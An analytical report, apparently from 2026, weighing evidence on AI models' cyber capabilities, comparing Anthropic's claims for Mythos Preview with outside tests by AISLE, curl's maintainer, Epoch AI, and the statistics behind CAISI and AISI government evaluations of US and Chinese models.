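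Anthropic's own test on Firefox 147 showed a far larger gap. It used real flaws that had been found and disclosed through an authorised programme. Mythos Preview had some success in 84% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. The summary's page on *Firefox 147* also gives results without the two easiest bugs:

| Model | Any success | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 0.8% |
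| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.6% | about 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.2% | 4.4% |

Believers in the leap could cite the 85.2% figure, while sceptics could cite 4.4%. Without those two bugs, Mythos Preview mostly achieved partial control, which may be a useful step in an attack but is not a complete attack.

In April, sceptics had good reason to want more evidence. One test could not distinguish between the models, another showed a gain that was open to interpretation, and Anthropic had designed the third. Most outsiders could not run the model themselves. Anthropic was also claiming that its own product was extraordinarily capable, and the main evidence that the model was dangerous was good publicity for the company.

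### What AISLE tested

The security startup AISLE made the most widely cited attempt to test the claim without access to Mythos Preview. Its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models that anyone can download. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the models recovered much of the same analysis, and concludes that the advantage lies in the system built around a model, including its security expertise, rather than in the model itself.

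*Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* reports that all eight models tested detected the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, that Anthropic had made its main example. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model recovered the core of a 27-year-old bug in the related system OpenBSD.

The result became a standard argument against Anthropic. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists the security experts Bruce Schneier, Davi Ottenheimer and Rock Lambros among those who quoted it, along with the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport. It also points out that AISLE had told the models which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. AISLE therefore tested whether models could recognise a flaw when shown the relevant code, whereas Anthropic's claim was about searching for flaws. A model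 that recognises a flaw in a short extract may never find that extract on its own among the millions of lines of code in an operating system.

Readers of the online discussion also worried about false alarms. One commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections out of 18, but also 12 false positives out of 18. That false-positive rate would make a real search impractical. Suppose one of a program's 1,000 sections of code contains a serious flaw. A model that always detects the flaw but also flags two-thirds of the sound sections would raise 667 alarms, 666 of them false. The count comes from one reader and a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. But even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms for one real flaw.

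The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* quotes Fort's answer to the search problem, which is that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will beat one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Cheap models can scan every section of a program, but the argument works only if checking the results is also cheap, and human experts cost far more than $0.11 per million tokens. Fort's emphasis on the surrounding system makes sense because a good system could filter out most false alarms. However, his test of isolated extracts did not show that such a system with small models would match Mythos Preview.

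AISLE has a commercial interest in the result, and its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* uses the same test to promote specialised security systems over the largest general models. That doesn't make the result wrong, and anyone with the extracts and the open models could repeat the test, which was not true of most of Anthropic's results. But the test supports only the conclusion that recognising these bugs did not require a model like Mythos Preview, which is narrower than what many people concluded from it. It provides little evidence about exploits, and The Decoder notes that AISLE left open a possible advantage for Mythos Preview there.

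### What happened with curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free tool that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl by Mythos Preview. The scan found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four other reports that Epoch AI counts as false positives. In a passage reposted on bubbles.town, Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He allowed that the model might be a little better than earlier tools, but saw no evidence of a significant advance.

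Stenberg knows the code as well as anyone, and he was judging reports about his own project rather than promoting a rival scanner. But he did not have ordinary access to the model. He signed a contract for access and waited weeks without getting it, then received an offer that involved someone else instead.

His conclusion also depends on how many flaws were left to find. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its developers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview could therefore find only flaws that those tools had missed. If two serious flaws remained, a scanner that finds 90% of such flaws would find 1.8 on average, and one that finds 30% would find 0.6. A single scan could easily find one flaw in either case. A fair comparison would run every tool on the same version of the code, from before any of them had scanned it.

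The scan may also have been more useful than the single vulnerability suggests. *Anthropic's Mythos Scanner Found a Real Vulnerability in curl* reports about 20 other bugs that were not security flaws. If all of them were real, 21 of roughly 25 reports were correct. That would help explain how Stenberg could complain about the hype while the curl maintainers, according to Epoch AI, remarked that there were few false positives.

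The curl result is good evidence that earlier AI tools were already strong at finding vulnerabilities, at least in code that people had scanned repeatedly. Like AISLE's test, it has little bearing on whether Mythos Preview was better at building exploits.

### Exploit development: a claim that outside evidence supported

Epoch AI's cyber index is mainly relevant to this skill. It estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A model on the trend line would have been expected to reach the same level around November 2026, but possibly as early as July 2026 or as late as May 2027. Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend even at the low end of that interval, so Anthropic's claim of an unusual jump holds up for this skill.

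Epoch put GPT-5.5 three months ahead of trend, with an interval of one to five months. Some of the uncertainty concerns the trend line, and an error there would move the estimates for both models in the same direction, so the slight overlap between their intervals doesn't mean that the models could well be equal. Epoch considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at exploits.

Two things had hidden that difference in the spring. First, the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was confused with the stronger April version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported near-equal results. AISI later found that the newer version was the first model to clear both of its cyber ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Second, many of the tests were close to saturated, so even the April version had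 little room to pull ahead.

The gap then appeared on newer, harder tests. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to large jumps on four of them: *ExploitBench*, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. *ExploitBench* came from researchers who published their tasks and grader, and the ranges belong to a government institute. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own set of 405 smart contracts (programs on the Ethereum blockchain) that people exploited between 2020 and 2025. The 100% score on it comes from Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested.

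The supporting evidence therefore came from outside the original card but was not entirely independent of Anthropic. Epoch lists the source of each score, so readers could remove SCONE-Bench and check whether the lead remains. They would still have to trust the people who ran Mythos Preview on the other three benchmarks, because the public could not run the model.

### Vulnerability discovery: a claim that is still open

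Strong models already scored near the maximum on the available public tests of vulnerability discovery, so Epoch AI instead counted the vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The number rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, and Epoch expected further growth because new discoveries take time to enter the public record.

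The trouble is that spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI was funding similar work through its Daybreak programme. The number of flaws found is roughly the amount spent multiplied by the number found per dollar:

flaws found = spending × flaws found per dollar

If organisations spent 3.6 times as much on searching, they could have found 3.6 times as many flaws with models no better than the old ones. If they spent only twice as much, the number found per dollar must have risen by 80%, which either better models or better software around them could explain. Without spending figures, it is impossible to tell from the count of disclosed flaws which of these happened.

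Reports from partners suggest some improvement. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. AWS considered it better than earlier models. Palo Alto Networks described a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's. These organisations had real code and skilled staff, so their judgement is valuable. But they were also partners in Anthropic's programme, and their reports are not controlled comparisons with older models on the same budget.

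Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. The clearest gains were probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Both depend partly on skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to fix first. These gains could save an organisation that receives hundreds of reports a great deal of expert time, even if the model found no additional flaws.

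A later result from Anthropic is consistent with this. SecurityWeek reports that on the company's private OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but stayed well behind at turning them into exploits. If models that differ greatly in exploit development can be nearly equal in discovery, a large gain in exploit development is weak evidence of a large gain in discovery. This is again a developer's own result on a test that outsiders cannot inspect.

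A simple experiment could directly test the disputed half of the claim. An evaluator could choose 20 programs that had received little AI scanning, freeze a copy of each, and run Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and a system built around small open models on every copy, giving each system the same spending limit. Maintainers would judge the reports without knowing which system had produced them. The number of confirmed flaws per dollar would measure discovery, and the share of incorrect reports would measure the burden on maintainers. If AISLE supplied the small-model system, the experiment would also test AISLE's argument about cheap search. The evaluator would need Anthropic's permission to include Mythos Preview, but could publish the totals before anyone had fixed the flaws without revealing how to exploit them.

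## Can outsiders check government test reports?

Readers may suspect government institutes of favouring their own country's companies, even though the institutes have no models to sell. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trailed the American frontier by about eight months. But DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

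CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains. The table groups the three mathematics tests together.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Who holds the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | Challenges are public |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | CAISI only |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | ARC Prize Foundation |
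| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | Public |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | Public |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | Public |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% | Questions are public |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the first three tests and by at most 7 on the others, so disputing those three tests calls most of the gap into question.

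### From scores to months

CAISI combines the results using item response theory, the kind of method from educational testing that Epoch AI uses for its index. Epoch applies it to whole benchmarks, while CAISI applies it to single tasks and leaves out the slope. The formula is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty.

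The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out δ, so the formula implies the same ratio on every task. CAISI rescales θ so that every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times DeepSeek's (3^(460/200)). GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and 58% of the time on one that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could plausibly be from 10 to 16.

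The eight-month figure comes from a different comparison. CAISI judges DeepSeek to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The published table of scores leaves out GPT-5, so readers cannot check that judgment test by test.

A single θ also hides how uneven DeepSeek's results are, since it nearly equals GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind in hacking. CAISI weights the five domains equally, so hacking counts for a fifth of the total. For readers interested mainly in hacking, the hacking scores of 71% and 32% are more informative than the eight-month figure.

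DeepSeek's 32% score is partly an estimate. CAISI ran the model on only a subset of the 285 hacking tasks and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest. With this method, an evaluator estimates the model's ability (θ) from the tasks it attempted and each task's difficulty (δ) from other models' results, then predicts the model's chance of solving each remaining task. CAISI does not say how many tasks it ran. If it ran 60, the 95% interval would be about 20% to 44%, which is far below GPT-5.5's score but close to Opus 4.6's.

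### Which tests only CAISI can run

On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a commenter called ollin pointed out that two of the tests with the largest gaps, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, were internal to CAISI. ollin thought DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". An evaluator can tilt a comparison by overlooking more of the bugs that affect certain models, and ollin would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluator had reached the opposite conclusion.

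This charge fits PortBench, but not the other two tests. CAISI named only PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 as held-out. The ARC-AGI-2 set belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, and a few other parties may have seen its tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, calls CTF-Archive a public benchmark.

The challenges in CTF-Archive were public well before the DeepSeek test. CAISI took them from a platform that Arizona State University developed. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025) describes the university's collection of more than 650 challenges from over a decade of contests, each in a ready-made environment. The files are on GitHub, and the collection's website, pwn.college's *CTF Archive*, describes the collection as open source.

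It is less clear whether CAISI has released its own selection. Neither of its reports lists the 285 tasks or gives a release date. The label "public" may only mean that the challenges came from public sources, since the July report also uses it for three sets of questions that CAISI assembled from mathematics contests. Until CAISI names the 285 tasks, outsiders cannot re-run this part of the evaluation, but they can replicate it by running the same models on all 650 challenges, or on the ones that few models solve.

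Old, public challenges carry risks of contamination and answer lookup. Lookup could slightly favour the American models, because the few cases that Hamin and Edelman found in CAISI's Cybench transcripts all involved OpenAI's models rather than DeepSeek's R1. However, CAISI has since restricted internet access.

PortBench's tasks are unpublished, so leaked solutions cannot easily explain the similar gap there, and a flaw in PortBench cannot explain the gap on CTF-Archive. Together, the two results are better evidence that DeepSeek was behind than either result alone. However, CAISI ran both benchmarks with the same general-purpose agent, so a fault in how that agent worked with DeepSeek could have lowered both scores.

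### What CAISI's precautions rule out

Among other precautions against bias, CAISI committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance, which prevents an evaluator from running many tests and reporting only those that DeepSeek failed. An evaluator could still choose tests at the outset that suit American models, and readers have to trust CAISI about when it made the commitment. Five of the nine benchmarks were clearly in use before V4, because CAISI refers readers to descriptions of them in its September 2025 report on DeepSeek's earlier models. CAISI describes the other four in the new report, and they include the three with the largest gaps.

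CAISI's choice of tests may have an innocent explanation. Strong models score above 90% on most of the older tests, so CAISI needed harder ones to tell them apart. Next time, CAISI could show that it chose its tests in advance by publishing the list, or a hash of it, before the developer releases the model.

The agency also published its main settings. It used the developer's recommended settings for DeepSeek, a standard agent from AISI's open-source testing software, and a budget of 1 million "weighted" tokens on CTF-Archive. In the July report, CAISI explains that output tokens count in full, new input counts at 23%, and total input counts at 2%. The low weight on total input matters because an agent rereads its history at every step. For example, an attempt with 200,000 tokens of output, 500,000 of new input, and 30 million of total input has a weighted count of 200,000 + 115,000 + 600,000,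 or 915,000. CAISI's budget is therefore closer to AISI's cap of 50 million ordinary tokens than it first appears.

Finally, CAISI reproduced the result that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A bad installation would probably have lowered the score. But answering a science question takes one reply, while a hacking attempt can take hundreds of commands. An unsuitable harness could therefore lower the model's scores on long tasks, where its gap to GPT-5.5 was largest, without affecting its score on the science questions. Reproducing a developer's result on a long agentic task would be a better check.

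### How much of the comparison outsiders can repeat

Anyone with enough hardware can download and test DeepSeek V4 Pro, but outsiders can't do the same with the American models. For the capability tests in its July report, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with system-level safeguards switched off, while the public versions have them on. In its May report, CAISI did not mention switching off safeguards, but GPT-5.5's score is almost identical in both reports (71% and 70.5%), so CAISI probably used the same runs. An outsider who gave the public version the same challenges might measure its refusals instead of its skill. DeepSeek's results are therefore easier to check than the American models', and an error that inflated GPT-5.5's score would be harder to find than one that lowered DeepSeek's.

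The July report covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking and found the model's ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. Both facts weigh somewhat against the suspicion that CAISI sets out to make Chinese models look weak.

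PortBench remains a problem, though, because nobody outside CAISI can run it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI replied that the model was significantly less capable than even Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own benchmarks, evidently PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%, a difference that chance could explain. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on the same test, which does support a gap between it and GLM-5.2. But the stronger claim, that GLM-5.2 was well behind Opus 4.6, depends on PortBench.

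CAISI said in May that it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench. A more helpful release would be the grid of results behind its estimates, with a row for each of the 35 models and a numbered column for each task. Anyone could then remove PortBench and recalculate the lag without seeing any of its tasks. CAISI could also follow its own advice and share transcripts for CTF-Archive, since those challenges are already public.

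### AISI's range: three in ten or six in ten

AISI's best-known results come from The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that it keeps private. The fullest public account is *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper by Folkerts and colleagues from AISI and Irregular. McFadyen and colleagues summarise the design. The model must steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which are grouped into nine milestones. The model uses Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and the testers tell it when it has finished but not how far it has got. Readers therefore know how the test is designed, but they cannot attempt it or check it for shortcuts.

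AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the model. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the success rate rose. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than one time in three.

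Results on another range make it more likely that the improvement is real. The earlier version could not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. These intervals also reflect only chance variation between repeated attempts on the same network, so they do not show how often the model would succeed on a different one. AISI also stresses that neither range has active defenders.

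AISI stated that it had tested a newer version, so readers can tell why the figure rose from 3 to 6. Some of its other figures are harder to reconcile.

### Figures that do not match

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. In AISI's later report on GPT-5.5, the figure was 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. The newer version of Mythos Preview is unlikely to explain the drop, because it was stronger. Digital Watch also says that no model had yet completed Cooling Tower, so the report did not yet include the newer version's results.

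Readers can roughly estimate the size of the difference from the published averages. The later report gave four models 71.4%, 68.6%, 52.4% and 48.6%. If AISI made five attempts at each task, as it did in April, all four figures fit a set of 21 expert tasks, with 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes in 105 attempts. No smaller set fits all four, although some larger ones do. With 21 tasks, the earlier 73% would be 77 successes, only five more than the 72 implied by the later report's 68.6%.

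A difference of five successes could easily be luck if AISI ran the model again. If it reused the April runs, it must have changed the tasks, the scoring or the budget. For example, it may have removed a faulty task, or reviewed the transcripts and rejected some successes. Readers cannot tell which happened, but the answer hardly affects the comparison with GPT-5.5, whose 71.4% falls between the two figures for Mythos Preview.

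The size of the task suite also varies. Digital Watch gives 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, while McFadyen and colleagues used 71. Those 71 are probably the tasks in the two harder tiers, and the other 24 the easier ones, because their cap of 50 million tokens matches the budget that AISI's April report gives only for the two harder tiers.

Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI later reported 3 of 10. AISI may have run ten new attempts or tested a different version of the model. The published material doesn't settle which, because The Decoder labels the model in AISI's later chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", while AISI's text refers only to GPT-5.5. A model with an unchanged success rate could easily succeed twice in one set of ten attempts and three times in the next.

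Outsiders can therefore show that these differences are small, but usually cannot find their cause. AISI could fix this without revealing any tasks by listing, next to each score, the date of the runs, the settings, and the versions of the model and task set. If AISI changes an old score, it could publish a dated correction, as OpenAI did in its log for GPT-6 Astra.

### The doubling time

AISI also estimates how fast models' hacking ability is growing. It assigns each task in its narrow suite the time a human expert would need, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

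Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, so the results for the strongest models depend heavily on those six. AISI did publish one useful check on its trend, which shows that the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

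METR has separately published results on its own software tasks that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. This is a form of replication, although software engineering and hacking are only related skills. The results therefore support the claim of rapid growth better than they support any particular doubling time for cyber skills.

It is also unclear how the time estimates fit with the expert-level scores. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 solves all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with no token cap, but it averages only 71.4% on expert-level tasks. If all six belong to the supposed set of 21, the model must have succeeded in only 60% of attempts (45 of 75) at the 15 shorter tasks. That is possible, because AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly. The six may also belong to a lower tier, or AISI may have left some expert tasks out of the time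 calculation. AISI could resolve this by listing the tier and estimated time of each numbered task, without revealing what the tasks are.

### Two institutes, one open model

Outsiders have the best chance of checking a government result when the model's weights and at least one of the tests are public. On 23 July 2026, AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which used both The Last Ones and the public *ExploitBench*. Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights by 27 July.

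Kimi K3 completed the private range once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Having a second government involved gives some reassurance about how the testers ran the range. But the two institutes conducted a single joint evaluation, so an unnoticed flaw in the range would have affected both institutes' conclusions.

The *ExploitBench* results are easier to check. Kimi K3 scored 32% and did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 bugs, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI do not name those models in the text, but the figure is close to the 18 that Lee and Brumley had reported for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's position on the institutes' chart of overall hacking ability is more uncertain than the other models' positions because it is based only on *ExploitBench*.

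The joint report and CAISI's own report also give different scores for GLM-5.2 on *ExploitBench*. CAISI reported 21.4% on 8 July, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the joint report gives 24%. The difference is nearly three standard errors, and neither report explains it. The institutes may have rerun the model with different settings or calculated the score differently. Since the model, the bugs and the grader are all public, an outsider can run the test under CAISI's published settings and see which figure the result is closer to.
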